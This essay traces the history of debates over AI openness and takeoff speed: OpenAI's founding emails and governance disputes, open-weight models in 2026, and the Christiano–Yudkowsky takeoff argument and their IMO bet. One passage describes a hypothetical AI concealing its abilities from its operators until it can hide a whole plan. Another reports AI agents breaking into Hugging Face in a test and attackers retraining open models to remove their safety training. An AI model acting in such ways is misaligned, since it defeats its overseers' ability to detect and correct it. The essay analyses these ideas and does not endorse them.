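Hassabis sent Musk the essay two weeks later. The first published copies of his email blacked out his name, but Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) gives it from a court exhibit. He congratulated Musk on landing a rocket, warned him that open-sourcing AI would not "magically solve the safety problem" and might increase the danger, and asked for his counter-arguments. Hassabis ran the laboratory that OpenAI was trying to overtake, so he also had a commercial reason to discourage it.

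Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied within the hour. He summarised its argument that, because safety takes extra work, publishing everything could let "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware" set off a hard takeoff with an unsafe machine. He added that as AI came nearer, it would "make sense to start being less open". He took the "Open" in OpenAI as a promise to share the benefits of AI once it existed, and thought it "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

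Sutskever didn't say how likely he thought a hard takeoff was. He added in brackets that sharing everything was still right in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk had written before the launch that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talent. Publishing helped attract researchers because many of them expected to publish, and those at Google, Facebook and Microsoft already did so regularly.

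These emails are good evidence that the arguments from the lists had reached the people building AI. Alexander took his case largely from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the head of one laboratory recommended his essay to the founders of another, and Sutskever used Vinge's vocabulary in his reply. But OpenAI already had the idea of limiting openness before the essay appeared. Altman had written in June 2015 that the group would keep discussing what to open-source, and in November he planned a rule requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

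Alexander's essay may have made OpenAI's founders more cautious in public. In December 2015, Altman had promised Levy that everything would be available. In March 2016, his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed telling *Wired* that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. Neither statement shows that the essay caused the change.

The record shows that Cascio's and Hibbard's proposals resembled OpenAI's, but not that they influenced it. The released emails from 2015 mention neither man, and OpenAI's founders could have learned to admire openness from ordinary software. Hibbard was still campaigning at the time. In *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, he lists an October 2015 article calling for more transparent AI, a March 2016 petition, and a reply five days later to people who said that open-source AI would teach careless builders how to make dangerous machines.

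Altman has given Yudkowsky much more credit. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. If he was right, Yudkowsky's warnings helped to start two of the companies he now wants governments to stop. But Altman was partly teasing a critic, and he wrote more than seven years after OpenAI was founded, so his tweet is weaker evidence than the emails.

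### "An AGI dictatorship"

In 2017 OpenAI's founders had to decide who would control the project, having concluded that it needed far more computing power than donations could buy. Sutskever estimated in July that someone could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. With enough money, he wrote, OpenAI had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". Vinge had used almost the same words about initial conditions in 1993, though Sutskever may not have known that.

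Later that month Musk forwarded a news article about China's plans to lead the world in AI, and Brockman replied with a path for OpenAI, which would remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit company in 2018 and eventually turn into a government project. He wrote "when: ??" beside the last step.

OpenAI (2024) published these emails in a post called *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. The company selected them while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, so the post can't be treated as a neutral history, but it includes long messages in Musk's own words. In September 2017 he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He expected to have a quarter of the influence on a board of about sixteen people. According to messages from the same month, he wanted between 50 and 60 per cent of the company.

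On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman told him they had made a mistake in nearly accepting. They wrote that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want this, but they had seen during the negotiation how much control mattered to him. They reminded him that OpenAI existed to make the future go well and "to avoid an AGI dictatorship".

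They said that they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create such a dictatorship, and that it therefore made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. In 2016 Musk had attributed a "one mind to rule the world philosophy" to DeepMind. Neither message includes evidence that Hassabis wanted such power.

How much Musk's promise to give up control mattered depended partly on how soon AGI arrived. If AGI was twenty years away, the new directors would be in place long before it, but they would be irrelevant if it came while he still had initial control. Sutskever and Brockman were also afraid that he would change his mind when the company made real progress. They asked Altman why he wanted so much to be chief executive and whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

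Musk answered nine minutes later in an email that begins, "Guys, I've had enough" (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). He told them either to leave and start something themselves or to continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they committed to stay. In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google without drastic action, and OpenAI's post says he proposed merging it into Tesla. Brockman wanted to keep OpenAI a nonprofit if possible, and warned against a race to the finish: "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." Musk left OpenAI's board in February.

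### Who controls OpenAI now

In March 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit arm, controlled by the nonprofit, with a limit on investors' returns. It also became less open, as Sutskever had predicted. In 2019 it delayed releasing the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months because of possible misuse. In 2023 it published GPT-4's test results but not its size or training methods, citing both safety and competition. Both were reasons to withhold the details, so we can't tell from the decision which mattered more.

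In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its authority to dismiss Altman as chief executive. Almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The staff's threat proved stronger than the board's legal right to choose who ran the company. Musk had told Sutskever and Brockman in 2017 that their ability to leave was their greatest power, but they had disagreed.

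In October 2025 OpenAI converted its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. It still has formal control because it can appoint and remove the company's directors. But Sam Altman's return days after the board fired him in 2023 gives some reason to doubt that the foundation could overrule the managers in a serious dispute.

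Musk, who had started the rival company xAI, sued in 2024 and accused Altman and Brockman of stealing a charity. OpenAI (2024) had already replied that March by publishing Sutskever's "less open" email and Musk's answer, as proof that Musk knew the mission didn't require open-sourcing AGI. The emails support OpenAI on that point but don't settle whether it could turn a charity's work into a business.

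No court has yet decided whether OpenAI broke its founding promises. According to Ruwitch (2026), Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, Altman and Brockman to lose their posts, and the for-profit company to be dismantled. In the trial, a nine-person advisory jury found on 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of discussion, that he had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports that Musk promised to appeal.

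### Open weights in 2026

The argument is now over whether to publish weights, the numbers a neural network learns during training. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and change it. OpenAI released two in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

By July 2026, American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models, which were among the best open-weight models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others published a letter defending open weights. *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed. IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying for more restrictions. But OpenAI soon signed the letter, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft,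 and Meta*.

The signatories wrote that competition keeps the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". Altman had drafted a similar line for OpenAI in December 2015, which said that AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few". The signatories also had commercial reasons for this view. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to many of the organisations that run open models.

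Open weights provide less than Hibbard asked for. A programmer can read source code and find a faulty line, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read in the same way. Outsiders can test the model and study its inner workings, but they can't inspect its design for bad intentions as Hibbard hoped.

Alexander has changed his mind too. In August 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he said he was neutral. He wrote that he and other critics of OpenAI's original plan had expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, letting anyone who obtained them match the leading laboratory. They hadn't known how much would depend on computing power and training. Today Dr. Amoral can download a model and use it, but he usually can't afford to train a better one. Sutskever had partly anticipated this in 2016, when he described his unscrupulous builder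 as having an overwhelming amount of hardware.

Alexander estimated that the best open models were about six months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, open models would make little difference to a takeoff lasting a week. They wouldn't help a careless group finish first, but they also wouldn't restrain the winner the way Altman had hoped many AIs would. In a takeoff lasting twenty years, a six-month gap is small, and open models could do much to keep power spread out. They would also put dangerous abilities within reach of many more people.

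In July 2026 an open model helped with defence in roughly the way Cascio had imagined. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with a closed model from Anthropic, whose safeguards couldn't identify its work as defensive. It then switched to an open Chinese model, GLM 5.2, and contained the attack quickly. The case shows why defenders may want a model that nobody else can restrict. Attackers want one too, and they can retrain an open model to ignore its safety training.

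Alexander expected criminals to do this. He preferred to wait because he thought the first serious hack or the first deaths from an AI-assisted biological attack would come well before anything worse, and that governments would react strongly to them. He admitted that AI might improve so fast that the first biological attack would already be very large. Waiting is also difficult to defend because a government can ban new releases after an attack but can't recall copies already downloaded, so the most capable model released before the ban would remain available.

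## Gradual or sudden? Christiano, Yudkowsky and the evidence to 2026

Alexander's plan to wait for a warning works only if AI does serious but survivable damage before it can do anything worse. In his February 2018 blog post *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, had given a general reason to expect this. He argued that weaker AI systems would transform the world before anyone built a superintelligence. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side, although he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky commented on the post at length in a chat room and then argued with Christiano there (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

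### Four years before one

Earlier writers had described takeoffs lasting hours or decades without agreeing on what they were measuring. Christiano chose to measure world output, the value of everything the world's economy produces in a year. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He also expected output to double over eight years before it first doubled over two.

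If output doubles in *T* years, it grows by 2^(1/*T*) − 1 a year:

| Doubling time | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly the present rate) | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9.1% |
| 4 years | 18.9% |
| 2 years | 41.4% |
| 1 year | 100% |

So Christiano's slow takeoff includes four years of growth averaging about 19 per cent a year. The world economy has never come close to that. Hanson's figure for the industrial era, a doubling every 15 years, equals 4.7 per cent a year. China's growth of about 10 per cent a year for three decades after 1978 was extraordinary for a large country, but its economy still took about seven years to double.

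Christiano meant a fast takeoff to be more abrupt than anything in history, though he later thought the agricultural revolution might match it if sped up 10,000 times. Kokotajlo searched estimates of past output for doublings that did not follow an earlier doubling taking four times as long. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300, and it had not doubled in the 1,200 years just before that. This case came close but technically did not count, because output had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output had also fallen between 1100 and 1300, so this was a different kind of acceleration from the one people expect from AI.

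Christiano pointed out that a slow takeoff, which he expected, means AI has a larger effect on the world *sooner*. If two people both expect superintelligence in 2040, the one who expects a slow takeoff thinks the economy will change drastically in the 2030s, while the other expects the 2030s to look fairly normal. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous, because people who disagree about takeoff usually disagree about the date as well. Someone who expects a sudden takeoff in 2030 expects large effects before someone who expects a slow one to begin in 2035. Christiano's point holds only if the timing of the effects is measured relative to the arrival of superintelligence instead of from today.

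Yudkowsky also rejected Christiano's description of the fast-takeoff view, in which growth jumps from 3 per cent a year to 3,000 per cent. He expected growth to stay at about 5 per cent until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He was willing to argue that the economy would not double over four years before it first doubled within one, provided that an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as the one-year doubling.

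### Why a worse version should come first

Christiano's main argument is that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the thing itself. If many people are trying to make the thing, somebody will finish the worse version first, and that version will be almost as useful. He expected an AI that could make the economy grow by perhaps 50 per cent a year to come before one that could make it grow by 100 per cent. He thought the gap between them would probably be years, not months or decades.

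He supported this with an economic argument. If a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world, somebody could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that would merely transform it, and collected six months of "absurd profits". Similarly, a rival could have spent less money earlier to gain a large military advantage, and used it to take the leader's AI away.

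If Christiano is right, no project can go from obscurity to world domination, because others will already have become rich and powerful with systems nearly as good. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* argues that in a slow takeoff, governments and a few giant companies compete and bargain as usual. They have time to test weaker systems, but nobody is in charge. In a fast takeoff, whoever has the first AI controls the whole process and doesn't have to lobby anyone. Yudkowsky would add that this person must first know how to control the AI.

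### Why the worse version might not matter

Yudkowsky agreed that a new technology nearly always has a precursor. Fermi's reactor, for example, was almost critical an hour before it became critical. But Christiano's argument also required that a slightly worse technology produce only a slightly worse mind, and that a slightly worse mind have only a slightly smaller effect on the world. Yudkowsky thought either step could fail.

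AlphaGo, for example, added few new ideas to earlier AI, yet it broke the trend in computer Go. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and no earlier company had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value.

The business examples show only that one firm can take most of a market. Christiano's definition concerns the output of the whole economy, and people bought things online before Amazon dominated the business. Yudkowsky conceded that a whole industry may earn money on the way to its greatest invention, and that somebody might sell a superhuman translator for six months before the end, but he didn't think this would change the outcome.

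His point about the second step is harder to answer. He noted that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the delay was bureaucratic. An AI that did it in an hour would therefore add almost nothing to output. The law might also keep AI from driving cars or building houses for years after it was able to. Output would then stay on its usual trend until an AI became powerful enough to ignore the law.

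An AI might also hide what it can do. If it could conceal only 95 per cent of a plan from its operators, it would expect to be caught, so it would wait to act until it could conceal everything. Its ability might grow smoothly the whole time, but people would see nothing unusual until it acted, and the change would seem sudden to them. This objection holds even if Christiano is right about the technology, as long as the AI has aims it wants to hide.

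Yudkowsky also thought the argument about profits assumed that each developer could safely use the most powerful AI it could build. If nobody knows how to control such a system, a sensible company six months behind the leader will not risk running its own at full power, and a less sensible one might lose control of its system before making any profit.

### Chimpanzees and the missing sales department

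The strongest example against Christiano was still the one Yudkowsky had used against Hanson. Chimpanzees have most of what a human brain has, but they have made no progress towards a space programme.

Christiano answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival in forests, not for usefulness. A talent for science is worth little there, so small changes that would have made them much better scientists went unused. AI companies constantly look for such changes because they can sell the results. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years before someone notices it has no sales department. Sales leap when the company opens one, but only because its managers had missed something obvious. Competing AI companies shouldn't miss many opportunities like that.

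Yudkowsky replied that the reason for the leap matters less than the fact that it was possible. He argued that evolution made fairly few changes to an ape's brain, and the result could chip flint and, with no further change, build nuclear reactors. At least one design therefore opens up a huge range of abilities at once, he reasoned, and AI researchers may come across it too. He accused Christiano of treating smooth progress as the default and finding reasons to excuse the one great exception.

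Both are partly right. Christiano gave a good reason not to expect AI to follow the same path as apes, but he didn't show that there were no more such leaps to find. Alexander's summary also shows how little we can learn about timing from the comparison. The seven million years between the common ancestor and modern humans are about 1.4 per cent of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared. The same fraction of AI's history since 1955 is about one year. That would be too short for a four-year doubling, but nobody has a reason to think that evolution and AI research follow the same schedule.

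### When AI doubles the speed of research

Christiano expected AI to become mediocre at improving AI before it became excellent at it. Yudkowsky thought the mediocre stage might last only a month, or an hour, and again pointed to the large difference between a nuclear reactor just below the critical point and one just above it.

In the conversation that followed, Christiano proposed a milestone: the moment when people and AI together make progress twice as fast as people would alone. He suggested that the next doubling of speed might then take another six months, the next three months, and so on. These intervals add up to

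6 + 3 + 1½ + ¾ + … = 12 months

This is the same series as in *Staring into the Singularity*, here used by a gradualist. It shows that Christiano accepted the feedback loop and that his takeoff is slow mainly before the milestone, though he didn't intend the series as a forecast to be extended to infinity.

Christiano asked why AI should overtake human researchers only when it could double its abilities in ten seconds. He thought it would more naturally overtake them when it was about as fast as they were, doubling its abilities in about a year. Yudkowsky asked when exactly in prehistory human intelligence had been as fast as evolution. He didn't think "as fast as the humans" described any real stage in the development of the odd prototypes he expected.

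They also disagreed about whether anyone could recognise the milestone. Yudkowsky asked whether it would count if a simple program helped to design a chip, and researchers using the chip then wrote a paper in one month instead of two. Christiano said no, because the whole field had to move twice as fast, bottlenecks included. If journal editors held everything up, the milestone would not arrive, and he would have been wrong. He proposed measuring progress by how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls, or by how the quality of results changes at constant spending. Yudkowsky doubted that either measure would capture what mattered.

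Christiano conceded that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research for a long time, and then one day started. Unused ability would have built up in the meantime. A pause in using AI for research could therefore make the eventual takeoff more sudden, unless people used the time to make it safer or to agree on rules for resuming.

### Looking for something to bet on

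Yudkowsky said that people who believed Hanson's arguments had been surprised by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Christiano replied that if Yudkowsky's views implied any predictions for 2015 to 2020, those had been more wrong than right, and he offered to bet on almost anything up to 2025.

They found this surprisingly hard. Christiano expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would greatly speed up programming before anything dramatic happened. Coding assistants have since developed roughly that way. But Yudkowsky had also expected better versions and imitators of Codex, OpenAI's programming model of 2021, so this didn't distinguish their views. He was most confident about what happens after an AI far exceeds human level, when the winner of a bet could not expect to collect.

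Yudkowsky later named three events that seemed likelier on Christiano's view than on his own:

- ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year
- the world economy doubling in any four years before the world ends
- someone spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model

Christiano didn't expect the first. He was happy to bet on the second, but pointed out that Yudkowsky could hardly win the bet until the world was close to ending. He expected the third only after people had already faced the danger from AI.

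In November 2021 they settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which the best school-age mathematicians attempt six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their forecasts. Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold at any contest from 2022 to 2025 at less than 8 per cent, and the chance of one solving the hardest problem at less than 4 per cent. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at more than 16 per cent.

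Neither expected a gold medal, so the score depends on how likely each thought the outcome was. A gold medal was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast as on Christiano's (16% ÷ 8%), and would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit. No gold medal was only about 1.1 times as likely on Christiano's forecast as on Yudkowsky's (92% ÷ 84%), and would earn Christiano about an eighth of a bit.

In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems reached silver standard by solving four problems, including problem 6, which is usually the hardest. But under Christiano's rule for choosing the hardest problem in advance, problem 3 counted as the hardest if it was about combinatorics, the mathematics of arrangements, and problem 6 was algebra. That was the case in 2024, and the systems failed problem 3.

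Shortly before the 2025 results, Christiano posted detailed terms on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI had to exist before the contest, keep to the time limits and submit one answer to each problem, with no partial credit. In July OpenAI said that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal standard without tools or the internet. According to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the model took the two sessions under the same rules as the human contestants. It solved five problems for 35 points out of 42, just enough for gold. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, noted that a Google model had got the same score on the same five problems. Christiano confirmed that the market should resolve in favour of gold.

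Yudkowsky had therefore made the better forecast, though neither AI solved problem 6, which was consistent with the 4 per cent chance Christiano had given an AI of solving the hardest problem. Christiano had expected that if an AI won gold, it would be a traditional theorem-proving program in a year when the problems suited it. He had thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve the hardest combinatorics problems. In 2025 he wrote that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of his expectations.

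The bet is weaker evidence about takeoff. Christiano wrote in 2022 that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent, but that he would change his mind less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems. He also warned that the result would be poor evidence about crowded industries, because few people had worked on proving theorems by machine. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. By bad luck, the contest had almost no problems of intermediate difficulty, which could have revealed a new ability.

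### A misleading name

One of the first readers of *Takeoff speeds* complained that "slow takeoff" suggests a science-fiction world in which robots as clever as people have lived among us for decades. Christiano, however, was describing a few years of chaos. His "slow" takeoff mostly corresponds to what Bostrom calls "moderate". Under Bostrom's definitions, which AI Impacts lists beside Christiano's, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

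The name also combines how long a takeoff lasts with how smooth it is. Suppose AI begins to transform the economy when developers can afford a training run of 3 × 10³³ operations, and becomes superintelligent when they can afford one of 10³⁴. If the size of training runs triples every year, superintelligence arrives about a year after the transformation begins. Progress is smooth, but governments have only about a year to respond. Some writers have therefore proposed the terms "smooth" and "sharp", and others "short" and "long". Tom Davidson, whose model of AI takeoff is the subject of *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, also disliked the usual terms.

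World output can also be a poor guide to AI progress. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually without visibly affecting output until it was about to overtake everything else. A reply preserved in *A slow takeoff might still look fast* calculates when this would happen, assuming that AI can replace human work completely, so that total output is human output plus AI output. If human output stays at 1 and AI output multiplies by *g* each year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output reaches 1/(*g* − 2). The reply considers *g* = 3, and the other rows follow from the same assumption.

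| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output when the one-year doubling begins, compared with human output | Growth of the whole economy in the previous four years |
|---|---|---|
| × 2.5 | 200% | 185% |
| × 3 | 100% | 98% |
| × 5 | 33% | 33% |
| × 10 | 12.5% | 12.5% |

At threefold growth, the economy almost doubles in the previous four years, and a little growth in human output completes the doubling. At tenfold growth, it falls far short of doubling. AI's growth is smooth in both cases, but by Christiano's definition the first takeoff is slow and the second is fast.

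The faster rows are plausible. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about fourteenfold between the beginning of 2025 and February 2026. One company's sales are a poor measure of all AI output, and some of the growth came at competitors' expense. But if AI output as a whole grew even half as fast until it rivalled human output, economic statistics would give little warning. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that people rely too much on world output when they think about AI timelines and takeoff speeds.

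### Measuring the acceleration

World output is still growing by about 3 per cent a year, so the four-year doubling that Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff requires has not visibly begun. There may soon be too little time to complete one before the first one-year doubling. If the one-year doubling began in January 2029, and growth was 3 per cent in both 2025 and 2026, output would have to grow by 37 per cent in both 2027 and 2028 to complete a four-year doubling first. The sooner someone expects superintelligence, the less likely they should consider a slow takeoff in this sense, even if they expect AI to improve steadily.

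Spending looks more like what Christiano expected. In 2021 he guessed that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and predicted that this would reach trillions by the time of takeoff, with revenues probably also in the trillions. Yudkowsky called this "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, but revenues are far short of trillions. DeepMind surprised the field with AlphaGo when few others were investing heavily, so a similar surprise is less likely in today's crowded industry.

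The most direct evidence concerns Christiano's milestone, AI that doubles the speed of AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of the share of its research and development that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from below 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, but Anthropic found no sustained doubling of progress.

These findings are compatible. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole would take 74 per cent as long, and progress would be 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to do half the work. At 90 per cent, progress would be ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. The share could therefore rise steadily while most of the acceleration came near the end. But supervision is also work, and if people must check everything, the share may never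 approach 100 per cent. AI could also raise the figures by running experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

Christiano had discussed this last stretch in 2018. He thought that by the time people left a process entirely, they would be slightly improving its results rather than delaying it. Yudkowsky answered that this did not describe well how cars replaced horses or how machines replaced people at Go. Whether it describes research depends on whether companies let Claude and its competitors work without waiting for approval, which is partly a decision about control.

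Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the 26 per cent needs independent checking. People are also bad at judging how much AI helps. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, sixteen experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they were allowed AI tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Those tools were much weaker than today's, but the programmers' mistake is a good reason not to rely on researchers' impressions.

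Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI development were not yet self-sustaining. In terms of Fermi's reactor, the multiplication factor is still below one, and progress depends on a continuing supply of chips, money and people from outside. Feedback can still multiply the effect of these inputs, tenfold if the factor is 0.9. While the factor was below one, Yudkowsky expected little to happen before a sudden change, whereas Christiano expected AI to become steadily more useful. A single estimate can't show which of them was right, but a series might if the estimates were precise enough to show how quickly the factor was approaching one.

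Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks who now warn about AI, published a paper the same month with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. According to the Brazilian magazine *Exame*, the more than twenty authors wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could by mid-2028 automate research projects that last months. In 1998 Hanson had found no published analysis in favour of explosive growth, whereas senior people at the leading laboratories now say in print that rapid acceleration is possible. They are extending trends, though, and a trend in the length of tasks AI can complete doesn't show how much faster research as a whole would go.

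### The Extropians meet again

On 9 January 2026, four veterans of the Extropians list met online to argue about AI: More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Natasha Vita-More, a designer and writer who helped lead the transhumanist movement. Peter Voss, who had founded A2I2, introduced the recording. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), written by a committed supporter of AI, reports more about control than about speed and gives no estimate from any of the four of how long a takeoff would last.

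Yudkowsky had moved furthest from his position on the old list. He now considered Friendly AI a failed project, because developers were building language models whose inner workings they couldn't inspect. He thought a superintelligence made this way would kill everyone. He still wanted a treaty that the United States and China would enforce by bombing if necessary, and he would count it a success if humanity survived, even if that required a conventional war. These views depend on nobody being able to regain control after takeoff, but not on takeoff lasting only hours.

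More saw a greater danger in *not* using advanced AI. Everyone alive is dying of old age, he argued, and AI might prevent it. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI could save them all, a ten-year delay would lead to about 600 million more deaths, or 7.5 per cent of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 7.5 percentage points. Yudkowsky thinks it would lower the risk by far more. Someone who still expects the gradual "Surge" More predicted in 1998 may think it would lower the risk by much less, since there would be time to correct mistakes.

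Vita-More questioned whether it was sensible to demand alignment, which means making an AI's values match ours. She told the others that they were all good people who had known one another for decades, and yet "We're not aligned." Friends can live with such differences because none of them can overpower the rest. Her remark is therefore more reassuring about a world where many AIs and people have similar amounts of power, which a gradual takeoff might produce, than about one where a single AI is far stronger than everybody else.

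Some participants preferred several imperfect layers of protection to Yudkowsky's demand for a method that works the first time. They suggested a "technological immune system", with vaccines against engineered diseases and "lawyer bots" to deal with dangerous AIs. Like Cascio's volunteers, these defences need time to respond, and each failure has to be survivable. The group also returned to the option More had preferred in 1999, enhancing human brains so that people could keep up with AI. Yudkowsky was sceptical.

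In 1998, Sandberg asked whether knowledge of AI would spread faster than AI improved. Mindplex mentions him in a discussion of who first imagined the machine that turns the world into paperclips. Sandberg and Yudkowsky each thought they might have been the first. Mindplex attributes no view on speed or control to Sandberg.
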